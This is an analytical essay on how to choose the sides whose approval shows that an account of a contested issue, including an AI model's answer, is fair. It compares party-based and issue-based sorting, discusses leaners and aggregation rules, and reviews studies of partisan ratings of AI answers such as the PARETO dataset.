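# Choosing the Sides Whose Approval Shows That a Presentation Is Fair

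## How an endorsement test works and why it needs named sides

An endorsement test checks whether an account of a contested matter is fair. The account passes if enough people on each relevant side approve of it. The matter can be a policy, such as a carbon tax, or a disputed period of history. The account can be a newspaper article, an encyclopedia entry, a textbook chapter or an answer from an AI model.

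The test has become more pressing because many people now ask AI models political questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app for the AI model Claude, in one week before the November 2026 elections. On Election Day, about 10% touched on politics, according to the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but on ballot measures and judicial races they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote.

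Suppose one of these people asks the model whether the state should give parents tax-funded vouchers for private or religious schools, and it replies with a few paragraphs. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that checking whether everything in the reply is true is not enough, because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. Building a machine that never changes anyone's mind would not help either, because it would have to lie to keep people's beliefs where they were. Stray instead proposes an endorsement test, with a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, as many people as possible from each side of the debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

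### Partition, measure and aggregation

That definition packs several decisions together, and they are easier to argue about one at a time.

The partition is the rule that sorts people into sides. A side is a group of people, or a stated position, whose approval the test requires. For the voucher question, the natural partition seems to be between people who favour vouchers and people who oppose them, but people could also be sorted by party, by religion, or by whether they have children at school. The text of the answer doesn't determine which partition is right. Some people will reject any partition that gives their opponents a place. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a large study of AI answers by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), one participant read a balanced answer on vouchers and objected that there are "not two sides of this coin".

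The measure of approval specifies who rates the text (the rater pool) and what they must say about it. Stray and colleagues put five statements to their 7,434 US participants, about approval, bias, fairness, how well the answer summed up the issue, and whether it included the participant's own view. Agreement with one statement correlated closely with agreement with the others, which is some evidence that the exact wording does not decide which answer comes out ahead. But the wording does affect the level of agreement. When participants got a balanced answer instead of one arguing their own side, agreement with "I approve of this AI response" fell by somewhat less than 10% on average, while agreement that the response was fair fell by 2% at most. A pass mark chosen for one wording therefore can't simply be reused for another.

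Stray and colleagues converted each five-step rating to a number from 0 to 1 and averaged these numbers. A score of 0.60 in their results therefore means that the average rating was a little above neutral, not that 60% of readers approved.

The last part of the test is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the approval of several sides into one verdict. Suppose two invented answers to the voucher question are compared. Answer A gets 80% approval from supporters and 50% from opponents, while answer B gets 49% and 55%. Answer B wins if the rule is to choose the smallest gap between the sides, 6 points against 30. Answer A wins if the rule is to choose the highest approval from the less satisfied side, 50% against 49%, and it also wins on the average or the product.

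A small gap in approval is also not enough, because an answer that 20% of each side approves of is perfectly balanced even though most people on both sides don't approve of it. Stray and colleagues therefore first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and from these they pick the one with the least imbalance. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores, imbalance can be measured by the difference $|s_1 - s_2|$ or the ratio $|\log(s_1/s_2)|$, or one can choose the answer with the highest minimum, $\min(s_1, s_2)$. If the frontier is continuous and each side prefers some of the answers on it, all three rules lead to the point where $s_1 = s_2$. With only a handful of answers, the rules can give different results, as they do for A and B, though in the study the choice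 of rule made little difference to which answer won.

All of these formulas start from $s_1$ and $s_2$, and those numbers exist only once somebody has sorted the readers.

### The ideological Turing test

The ideological Turing test is a well-known earlier form of the idea that a side should judge how others describe it. The economist Paul Krugman claimed in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied in a post at Econlib (2011) that this ability could be measured rather than just asserted. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its holders do.

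Caplan sketched a test in which he would join a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour, then vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarian PhDs and an audience of libertarians. The judges have to be people who hold the view being imitated. A commenter under the post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool fellow liberals much more easily than conservatives. This seems plausible, since the liberals would be judging the imitation by their own idea of conservatism.

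The judges also must not know who is speaking. A libertarian blogger tried the test within days by writing liberal arguments, and more readers thought the attempt failed than thought it succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the blogger partly blamed the fact that readers knew the author was a libertarian and were on their guard. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by not telling participants which model had written an answer or what instructions it had received.

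Caplan's version also shows how easily the sides can shift. Krugman had talked about liberals and conservatives, and about rival schools of economists, but Caplan's second panel consists of libertarians. Caplan defends the switch in a footnote, saying that libertarians are rarer than conservatives in the general population, but prominent libertarian economists and philosophers outnumber prominent conservative ones. Whether or not one accepts this reason for choosing sides by their intellectual standing rather than their share of the population, Krugman could fail Caplan's test badly and still be right about conservatives.

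An ideological Turing test deals with one view at a time. An endorsement test of a whole text is harder to pass, because each side also reads the case for the other. Stray and colleagues found that conservatives' approval of an answer about abortion was 26% lower when it was balanced, with a paragraph for each side, than when it was written from the conservative side. The researchers attributed the drop to readers who disliked seeing the other side included at all.

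### Across which spectrum?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has taken up both ideas. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) made the ideological Turing test a goal for Claude, so that when the model describes a side's views, people on that side should "recognize and support" the description. Anthropic also wrote there that it wants Claude to be seen as fair and trustworthy "by people across the political spectrum". The same phrase appears in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) uses a variant, referring to prompts with views "from across the political spectrum".

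None of these documents defines the spectrum. Most American readers will think of a line from left to right. The company probably means something similar, since it says that its own evaluation, in which an AI model grades paired prompts, dealt mainly with current US politics. But people also divide by class, religion, region and trust in institutions. Political scientists call such lasting divisions cleavages. When cleavages are cross-cutting, opponents on one are often allies on another.

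An invented example shows how much the choice of sides can matter. Four equal-sized groups of readers rate the voucher answer. Two groups are on the left and two are on the right. On each side, one group trusts institutions such as universities, courts and the press, and the other distrusts them. The answer relies heavily on official statistics and academic studies. In each trusting group 90% of readers approve of it, and in each distrusting group 30% do.

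| How the readers are sorted | Approval on one side | Approval on the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Trusting and distrusting | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

When readers are grouped by left and right, the answer looks balanced and passes any test that requires half of each side to approve. When the same ratings are grouped by trust, the answer fails that test because seven in ten distrusting readers do not approve. A different aggregation rule would not reveal this problem to someone who chose left and right, because the gap between those two sides' approval rates is zero, their ratio is one, and the minimum equals the average.

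The example is an extreme case because trust is unrelated to ideology. More generally, if a share $p$ of the left and a share $q$ of the right are trusting, approval is $30 + 60p$ per cent on the left and $30 + 60q$ per cent on the right, a gap of $60(p - q)$ points. If 70% of the left and 30% of the right trust institutions, the two sides approve at 72% and 48%. This 24-point gap is much smaller than the 60-point gap between trusting and distrusting readers, and an analyst who had only the party labels would probably read it as a mild slant to the left. That reading suggests making the text friendlier to the right, which might do nothing for distrusting readers on either side.

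Sorting readers by both lines at once and requiring approval from all four groups would catch the problem here. But as the sides get smaller, the lowest approval among them can only stay the same or fall, because a large side's figure is an average of the figures inside it. If the analyst keeps splitting, each reader eventually becomes a separate side and the test requires unanimity. So at some point a person has to say which divisions matter, and give reasons that don't come from the ratings.

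### Approval and accuracy

A text can be wrong even if the right sides have been chosen and all of them approve. For example, many people believe the myth that educated Europeans in 1492 thought the earth was flat. An account of Columbus that repeats it may well lose no approval among his admirers or his critics, because the mistake favours neither. An accurate account can also fail the test because one side refuses to believe a true statement in it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect), so disapproval is weak evidence that a text is unfair.

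Stray and colleagues concede that approval is not the same as truth. They limited their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect the test to push answers towards accuracy, since people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and approval will drop, but they have not yet checked this. Their reasoning seems sound for falsehoods that help one side, because the other side has a motive to catch them. The test gives no protection against falsehoods that both sides believe or that neither cares about. Historical accounts are more exposed to these than answers to policy questions, because they contain more plain fact.

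The 2025 post refers to Claude being seen as fair, while Claude's constitution uses the phrase "rightly seen as fair" and separately calls for factual accuracy. On this reading, an answer should earn approval across the spectrum by being fair and accurate, and a high score could not make up for an error.

### Four ways of fixing the sides

Researchers and developers have settled on four main ways of saying who the sides are.

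- They can use party identification, the party a person says they belong to or lean towards, or a person's declared ideology. Democrats and Republicans would then each have to approve of the voucher answer.
- They can use issue positions, people's own answers on the matter in dispute, which puts a Republican who opposes vouchers on the same side as the Democrats who oppose them.
- They can ask for no declaration and have a statistical model infer a latent dimension, a line of disagreement that shows up only in how people rate or vote. This is a common basis for bridging, the selection of content that people who usually disagree both approve of. It also requires an anchor, meaning the viewpoint that counts as neutral when the method separates quality from slant.
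- They can rely on expert reconstruction, in which researchers, editors or developers write down each side's position themselves and check the answer against it. In that case no supporter or opponent of vouchers need ever read the answer.

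## Sides taken from people's declared party or ideology

Asking people which party they support is the easiest way to sort them into sides. It takes one or two questions, and many survey panels already hold the answers. Outsiders can read the question and use published polls of Americans' party support to check whether the rater pool resembles the country. The method also respects how people describe themselves, since researchers don't reclassify a self-described Democrat as a conservative based on their opinions.

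A person's declared party or ideology also indicates their opinions on many issues. Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, a study for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, sorted Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions, mostly about political values. They did not use party to form the groups, yet two were almost entirely Democratic and two almost entirely Republican. A tester with hundreds of AI answers on taxes, guns and immigration can therefore have one pool of Democrats and Republicans judge them all, instead of recruiting a new pool for each issue.

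Partisans are also the people who complain of bias. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2025) describes President Trump's campaign against what Trump calls "woke AI". A test that sorted readers by age or region could not address that complaint. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants read a short message accusing it of bias against their party.

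### Measuring party and ideology

The standard American method of identifying people's party has two steps. Gallup first asks people whether, as of today, they consider themselves a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, then asks independents which party they lean to more (*Quarterly Party Affiliation*, 2025). Independents who name a party are called "leaners". The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, also asks partisans whether their attachment is strong. Together the answers give a seven-point scale: strong Democrat, weak Democrat, independent leaning Democratic, independent, independent leaning Republican, weak Republican, strong Republican.

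Surveys ask about ideology separately from party. Americans usually place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Surveys elsewhere often use a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), which also works in countries with too many parties to treat each as a side. In Gallup's 2025 data, reported by the radio station WIBC, 35% of Americans called themselves conservative, 33% moderate and 28% liberal. Party and ideology overlap only partly. About half of independents call themselves moderate, but so do about three in ten Democrats, according to AP's *Young Americans are increasingly rejecting the Democratic and Republican parties* (2026).

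When Americans are first asked their party, more say they are independents than Republicans or Democrats. Gallup found that a record 45% identified as independents in 2025, compared with 27% for each party (Jones, 2026, *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*). A CNN poll in May 2026 put independents at 47%, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* gives the fullest recent breakdown, based on 5,511 adults interviewed between January and June 2026: 28% Republicans, 15% who lean Republican, 19% who lean Democratic and 29% Democrats. Another 10% did not lean either way or did not answer.

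### Where to put the leaners

A tester who wants two sides has to decide what to do with the 34% who lean toward a party. This decision can change the verdict, as an invented example using Pew's group sizes shows. Suppose an answer on school vouchers gets approval from 56% of Republicans, 35% of those who lean Republican, 40% of those who lean to neither party, 52% of those who lean Democratic and 60% of Democrats. To pass, the answer needs approval from at least half of every side.

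| Sorting rule | Republican side | Democratic side | Independent side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all independents | 56% | 60% | none | Pass |
| Count leaners with their party | 49% | 57% | none | Fail |
| Make all independents a third side | 56% | 60% | 43% | Fail |

The answer fails under both the second and third rules, but its author would have a different problem to fix under each. The author would look for whatever puts off Republicans under the second rule. Republicans seem content under the third, and the problem is with independents.

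Leaners have this much influence because there are so many of them. When the tester counts them with the party they lean toward, they make up about 35% of the Republican side and 40% of the Democratic side. If their approval is 10 points lower than that of declared partisans, including them lowers the side's score by about 4 points.

Most researchers count leaners as partisans. Pew Research Center does so because leaners think and behave much more like supporters of the party they lean to than like independents who lean the other way. A YouGov report on the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, does the same and cites a long line of political science research in support.

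This evidence justifies grouping Republican leaners with Republicans if the only alternative is the Democrats. It doesn't show that leaners and declared partisans would judge a text alike. Shepard (2026), in *Why Americans Identify as Republicans and Democrats*, analysed a survey of 9,750 adults and found that leaners are moved more by opposition to the other party's policies than by support for the policies of the party they lean towards. Such a leaner may be quick to notice when an answer about vouchers favours the opposing party, but may not recognise the case for the party they lean towards as their own view.

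The membership of the sides also changes as political conditions change. Between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of adults calling themselves Republicans fell from 31% to 28%. Gallup found that independents moved towards the Democrats over Trump's first year back in office without thinking any better of the party. AP attributed the shift to their growing dislike of the president. If people who change sides judge a text differently from those who stay, both sides' approval of it can change even though no reader has changed their mind about the text.

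The most sensible default is probably to count leaners with their party but also publish their approval separately, so readers can see whether the verdict depends on them.

### How partisans rated 24 AI models

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put questions on 30 political topics to 24 AI models from eight companies. The topics included school vouchers, gun control, transgender rights, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. The researchers then had 10,007 Americans, grouped by party, rate the answers. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes two of the questions, and both name the alternatives. One asks whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is.

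Respondents saw two answers at a time, without the models' names. Grimmer said in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then in which direction. The study collected 180,126 of these assessments, 18 for each respondent. It measured perceived slant, which is related to approval but not the same.

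Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reported for Stanford's business school that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a milder one in seven.

Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Both Democrats and Republicans rated Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its freedom from bias, second most slanted. Harrison also writes that respondents' average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. That is hard to reconcile with Republicans finding a slant at every company, unless some of the slants they reported were too small to distinguish from chance.

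Individual models differed even more by topic. On a scale where zero means no slant and negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats, OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and Fox Business reports that respondents saw it as leaning left on 27 topics and as neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw it as leaning left on six topics, right on three and neither way on 21.

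The models' answers about the death penalty illustrate what respondents were reacting to. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition because executions allow no second chance, and left out victims' families and deterrence. Respondents saw this as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted a Google model to be neutral, its answer included strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no consensus.

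Instructions like this generally had a similar effect. The models used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents found the answers less slanted and better. Perceived slant fell especially sharply among Republicans, who also became slightly more interested in using the models, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. A one-line instruction can therefore substantially change how a text looks to partisans. The study did not measure whether either party's supporters thought the new answers gave a better account of their own view.

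The models in the study are now old. Hall writes that when the three researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025, every major model except Gemini still looked noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok was now the most slanted. In June 2026, The Washington Post adapted the study's questions to test newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of these models still leaned left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases.

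But the Post limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter scored them instead of a panel of partisans. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reran the test and found that the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% when the Post's other standing instructions were also removed. Part of the apparent slant may come from answers having no room for a second argument.

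### What agreement between the parties shows

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on the direction of the slant. Democrats on average said that the answers favoured their own side, which they had no obvious motive to say. This is hard to explain by partisan hostility alone, because the hostile media effect would lead each side to see the answers as tilted against it.

The agreement shows a developer which way to move an answer, but not where neutral is. Imagine the answers on a line from left to right. Democrats see no slant at a point $d$, and Republicans see none at a point $r$ to its right. Both parties call an answer left-leaning only if it lies to the left of $d$, so their agreement shows that moving it some way to the right would reduce the slant both of them see. Between $d$ and $r$, Democrats see a slant to the right while Republicans still see one to the left, so counting who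 agrees on the direction no longer helps. Some models may already have been close to $d$ in late summer 2025. Hall shows party-by-party results for five models. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in all five, but Democrats saw it in only three.

People can also notice a slant and still approve of the answer. A Democrat might see that an answer about vouchers favours the Democratic position and be happy with it. Hall has some evidence against this worry, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers scored as unslanted. This gives some hope that one text can satisfy both parties. But if the same people made both judgements, some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

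Agreement also does not show that the answers were wrong, because perceived slant, like approval, does not measure accuracy. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics that depend mainly on values, so they do not think respondents were mistaking plain facts for slant.

### Five self-described groups at AllSides

AllSides, a US company that rates the slant of news outlets, asks readers to judge headlines and articles without knowing where they come from. In its *Spectrum News Blind Bias Surveys 2021*, participants place themselves in one of five ideological groups instead of two (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right), and AllSides adjusts the results so that a large group does not outweigh a small one. It uses averages and the most common ratings, both within each group and across all five, rather than a majority vote.

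AllSides also asks about party, and the answers divide people differently from their ratings of their own politics. In one survey of 1,009 people, 465 were independents and 114 chose "something else", so 579 belonged to neither party. Only 309 people put themselves in the Center group. Even if all 309 were among the non-partisans, at least 270 people with no party placed themselves to the left or right of centre. A test based on declared party would have required either leaving these people out or asking which way they leaned.

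But dividing people into more groups makes each group smaller. Another AllSides survey had 543 participants, of whom 171 were Lean Right and 28 were Right. If each group counts equally, one person in the Right group has as much influence as about six in the Lean Right group. Even if those 28 people were a random sample, an approval rate of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 19 points. People who volunteer for a media bias survey probably aren't a random sample, and weighting the five groups equally doesn't correct for who within each group takes part.

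In the same survey, every group placed the Wall Street Journal's opinion section left of center on average, although it has long had a conservative reputation. The two groups on the right rated it Left, and the others rated it Lean Left. The groups may have judged the pieces they saw correctly, since AllSides shows only a small sample (ten or twelve pieces in some of its surveys). But in that case, their agreement is weak evidence about the outlet as a whole.

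AllSides does not treat readers' ratings as final. In *How Readers Rated Media Bias*, just under 65% of participants rated The Epoch Times as Center, but AllSides' editors rated it Lean Right after their own review.

### Objections to declared sides

Party and ideological labels match people's policy views only loosely. Kiley and colleagues found that most Americans in both parties are not consistently liberal or conservative. Roughly 15% of Republicans and Republican leaners have values that place them in a left-of-centre group, and a similar share of Democrats fall right of centre.

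As with trust in institutions, when party labels match people's outlooks only loosely, the approval gap between parties is smaller than the gap between outlooks. If the other 85% of each party all share their party's outlook, a 20-point approval gap between people with left-wing and right-wing values becomes a gap of only $(0.85 - 0.15) \times 20 = 14$ points between the parties. The true match is looser, because some of that 85% belong to a politically divided middle group.

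The reply is that a Republican with liberal values is still a Republican. If a developer wants supporters of both parties to trust its model, their approval is what counts, whatever they think about vouchers. This seems right for that purpose, but the defence is weaker if the developer wants to know whether an answer states the case for vouchers fairly, since some of the Republicans judging it would never make that case. Sorting people by their position on vouchers would suit that aim better.

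Parties also change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* notes that doubts about tariffs were common among Republicans before Trump, so the same defence of free trade could look Republican in one decade and Democratic in the next. One can answer that fairness to the parties means fairness to them as they are now, and that Gallup's question also refers to today. Testers would then need to date their verdicts and repeat the survey from time to time, which Hall considers too expensive to do regularly at this scale. The problem is worse for historical accounts. A school textbook may stay in use for ten years, and today's Democrats and Republicans poorly represent the people who fought over the tariff in the nineteenth century.

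Factions within each party also disagree. Kiley and colleagues divide the right into four groups. In the two most conservative groups, 83% and 73% want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, compared with 46% and 43% in the other two. Most of the "Pragmatic and Polite Right" support a path to legal status for undocumented immigrants, while most people in the two most conservative groups want to deport them. On the left, 66% of "Leftward Progressives" like politicians who identify as democratic socialists, compared with 22% of the "Left-Out Left". An answer on immigration could therefore get a middling score from Republicans because one faction liked it and another detested it.

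A tester could use the nine groups as the sides, but would then have to ask each rater 30 questions and win the approval of nine groups instead of two. It would be easier to keep the two parties as the sides and report how widely approval varies within each. The tester should also check which factions the raters come from, because the most ideological groups are also the most politically active, and an open call for volunteers will probably attract too many of their members.

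The remaining objection is that people outside the parties have no say. IVN (2026), a news site for independent voters, criticises pollsters for sorting independents by the party they lean toward, since these people have just declined to join a party. The complaint has some force here because the method's appeal is that it accepts people's own descriptions of themselves.

Making independents a third side, as in the last row of the voucher table, gives them a say but treats them as though they had a common view. In Pew's figures, 19 of every 44 independents lean Democratic and 15 lean Republican, so their average approval can hide a partisan split. There is a better case for separately counting the 10% of adults with no stated lean. No party represents them, and a text written to satisfy Democrats and Republicans may be full of party arguments that mean little to them. It is less clear whether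 they should be able to fail a text that both parties accept. They are defined mainly by what they don't support, so they have no position of their own for the text to leave out, which is a reason to report their approval without giving them a veto.

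## Sides taken from people's answers on the issue itself

A tester checking whether an answer states the case for school vouchers fairly can group readers by asking whether they favour vouchers, rather than by party. Stray and colleagues do this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, where the sides are the people for a policy and the people against it. Two readers can therefore be on the same side about vouchers and on opposite sides of another issue. In the 2025 essay that first proposed the test, Stray explained that people in an escalating conflict tend to gather into two large groups, such as liberals and conservatives, but that the sides in a particular debate still depend on the issue.

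Sorting people by their views on the death penalty produces quite different sides from sorting them by party. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report that 66% of Americans favour it and 32% oppose it. Republicans and Republican leaners favour it by 84% to 15%, but Democrats and Democratic leaners split 51% to 48%. Together with Pew's latest figures on party, these shares imply that more than a third of the death penalty's supporters are Democrats or lean Democratic.

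A test based on party would miss much of a disagreement like the one over the death penalty. If approval of an answer were 30 percentage points higher among supporters of the death penalty than among opponents, and nothing else affected approval, the gap between the parties would be only about 10 points.

### Maximum equal approval

With sides formed this way, $s_1$ is an answer's average rating among people who favour the policy, and $s_2$ is its average among people who oppose it. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the Pareto frontier, which excludes any answer that another one beats, whose two scores are closest. For a prompt $x$ with frontier $\mathcal{P}(x)$, that answer is

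$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|$$

Five invented answers about vouchers show how the rule works.

| Answer | Supporters ($s_1$) | Opponents ($s_2$) | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for vouchers | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Argues against vouchers | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Gives both cases, with more detail in favour | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 | Yes |
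| Gives both cases equal room | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Avoids the question | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | No |

The evasive answer has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that gives the two cases equal space. The equal-space answer wins because it has the smallest gap of the remaining four.

In theory there is only one winner. If two answers both have $s_1 = s_2$, the one with the higher scores beats the other, so they can't both be on the frontier. Stray and colleagues also expect the frontier to cross the line of equal scores, because writers can make endless small changes to a text and each may shift approval slightly. In practice they know only the scores of the answers they have tested, so their winner is the best of those. If nobody had written the fourth answer in the table, the third would have won despite its visible tilt towards supporters.

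The formula does not weight the sides by size. Since there are about twice as many supporters of the death penalty as opponents, each opponent would have about twice as much influence on the result as each supporter. Stray and colleagues welcome this as a protection for minorities. They think neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, so that both go on using the same source of information.

They also discuss the objection that equal treatment preserves the status quo when one side has much more power than the other. They reply that their rule helps the smaller side, which is often the less powerful one. They add that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side has more power. Their data give some support to the claim that favouring one side would drive the other away. Participants who approved of an answer also tended to say that they could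 trust the AI and would use it again, although nobody checked whether they did.

### Choosing the question that creates the sides

People can't be for or against "guns", so the researchers needed a specific question for each issue, which they call the canonical question. They looked for questions that pollsters had already asked, first in the Roper Center's iPoll archive of US surveys and then on the internet. They considered how common, credible and complex each question was, and whether its answers captured the main disagreement.

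For gun control, the researchers found three recurring questions: whether it is more important to protect gun rights or to control gun violence, whether people favour stricter gun laws, and whether protecting the right to own guns matters more than controlling gun ownership. They preferred the third, which pollsters had used in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024. The researchers' own version is whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights".

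The choice of question matters because someone who values the right to own guns may also want tougher background checks. That person would favour stricter laws if asked the second question but might choose gun rights if asked the third. They would then judge the answer for the other side, even though their opinions hadn't changed.

Relying on established questions limits the researchers' freedom to pick one that suits them, but it works best for issues that pollsters have long followed, such as labour unions, on which the archive has polls going back to 1940. A textbook chapter on the causes of a war may raise five disputes that have no established poll questions.

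### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tried their standard on 20 US issues and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They took the prompts from Reddit so that they would resemble what people really ask, including loaded questions. Each issue has ten prompts, two at each of five levels from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. The researchers sometimes turned a comment into a question, and they wrote a neutral question about vouchers themselves because they couldn't find a suitable one.

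Five AI models gave their default responses to all 200 prompts. GPT-5.4 also wrote three responses to each prompt, one arguing for the policy, one against it and one balanced. To make the balanced response, it shortened the two one-sided arguments to equal length and added a brief opening and a closing on the trade-offs. The researchers varied which side came first and kept all 1,600 responses to about 150 words each.

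The 7,434 participants came from Prolific, an online panel. The researchers recruited by declared ideology, aiming for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, but formed the sides only from people's positions on each issue. Each participant was given four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they chose one of two positions, read a prompt and one response to it, and rated their agreement with the five statements about the response and two more about the AI that wrote it. This produced 208,152 ratings.

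This total amounts to only about 19 readers per response, or nine or ten on each side, which is too few to judge a single text. The researchers therefore compare types of response, such as Claude's default, by averaging over the ten prompts on an issue. If the sides are equal in size, each average rests on roughly 90 readers per side. Small differences on a single issue may still be due to chance.

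### Which responses both sides approved of

To add up results across issues, Stray and colleagues labelled one position on each issue liberal and the other conservative. The scores below are for the statement "I approve of this AI response".

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
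| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |

On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best responses on vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 with both, while those on abortion and healthcare scored lower. This is encouraging, because Stray had worried in 2025 that on the most heated questions the best answer might win approval from only 20% of each side. The figures are not directly comparable, since the scores are average ratings and the 20% is a share of people. Stray's worry also concerned whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, a question the study did not include.

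The balanced response did best, but it had an advantage. GPT-5.4 was given both positions when it wrote that response, and the researchers used the same positions to sort the judges. The default responses were based on the user's prompt alone. The researchers point out that success still wasn't guaranteed, because one side might have disliked AI in general or thought its case was poorly argued. Default responses won on the other eight issues, so a balanced format isn't always needed.

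In their comments, 66% of participants who rated a balanced response highly praised its balance, and 40% said it was impartial even though they disagreed with parts of it. The figures for default responses were 29% and 19%. Fewer people praised the balanced responses than the default ones for being clear and concise (72% against 82%). Among the few who strongly disliked a balanced response, one in ten complained of false balance. An AI model classified these comments, so the percentages are approximate.

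Balance also reduced approval more on some issues than on others. On moving police funding to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower for the balanced response than for one arguing that side's case. Responses to charged prompts also got significantly lower ratings than responses to neutral ones, a difference that tests based on carefully worded survey questions would not reveal.

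### How far each model leaned, and where the lean reversed

Four of the five default models did better with the liberal side. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, at 0.12, and about half that for Claude. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found a gap in the same direction when they sorted raters by party. But the liberal side here is defined by answers on the issue itself, so it includes every conservative who approves of labour unions and every Republican who opposes the death penalty. A higher score from that side therefore does not show that self-described liberals liked the responses more.

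Grok's average gap was only 0.01, the same as for the balanced response, yet Grok did not win on any issue. Its responses were more popular with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. These leans cancelled out in the average, so a developer who reported only the average gap would make Grok look as balanced as the responses written for balance.

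On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the default models got more approval from the conservative side. The canonical question on hate speech is whether the First Amendment should protect it, and the conservative position is that it should. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that it does. A response that only explains the law may therefore please people who agree with the law, which would be a different problem from favouring conservatives. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

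### What the study shows about party-based sides

Stray and colleagues show that sides based on party would have different members from sides based on answers to the issue, since most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. They do not score the responses by party or ideology, so they have not shown that party-based sides would have picked different winners.

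The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which finds the lines along which people's answers vary most. The first line roughly separated liberals from conservatives, although each side included people of every ideology. The second accounted for almost as much variation, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty followed it more closely than the first.

That second line is less certain than it may seem because each person answered only four of the 20 issue questions. Any two issues therefore have only about 235 participants in common, and most of the data the method needs are missing. When the researchers coded answers as liberal or conservative, all the correlations between issues were positive. People who take the liberal position on one issue are thus somewhat more likely to take it on another, as a test based on declared ideology assumes.

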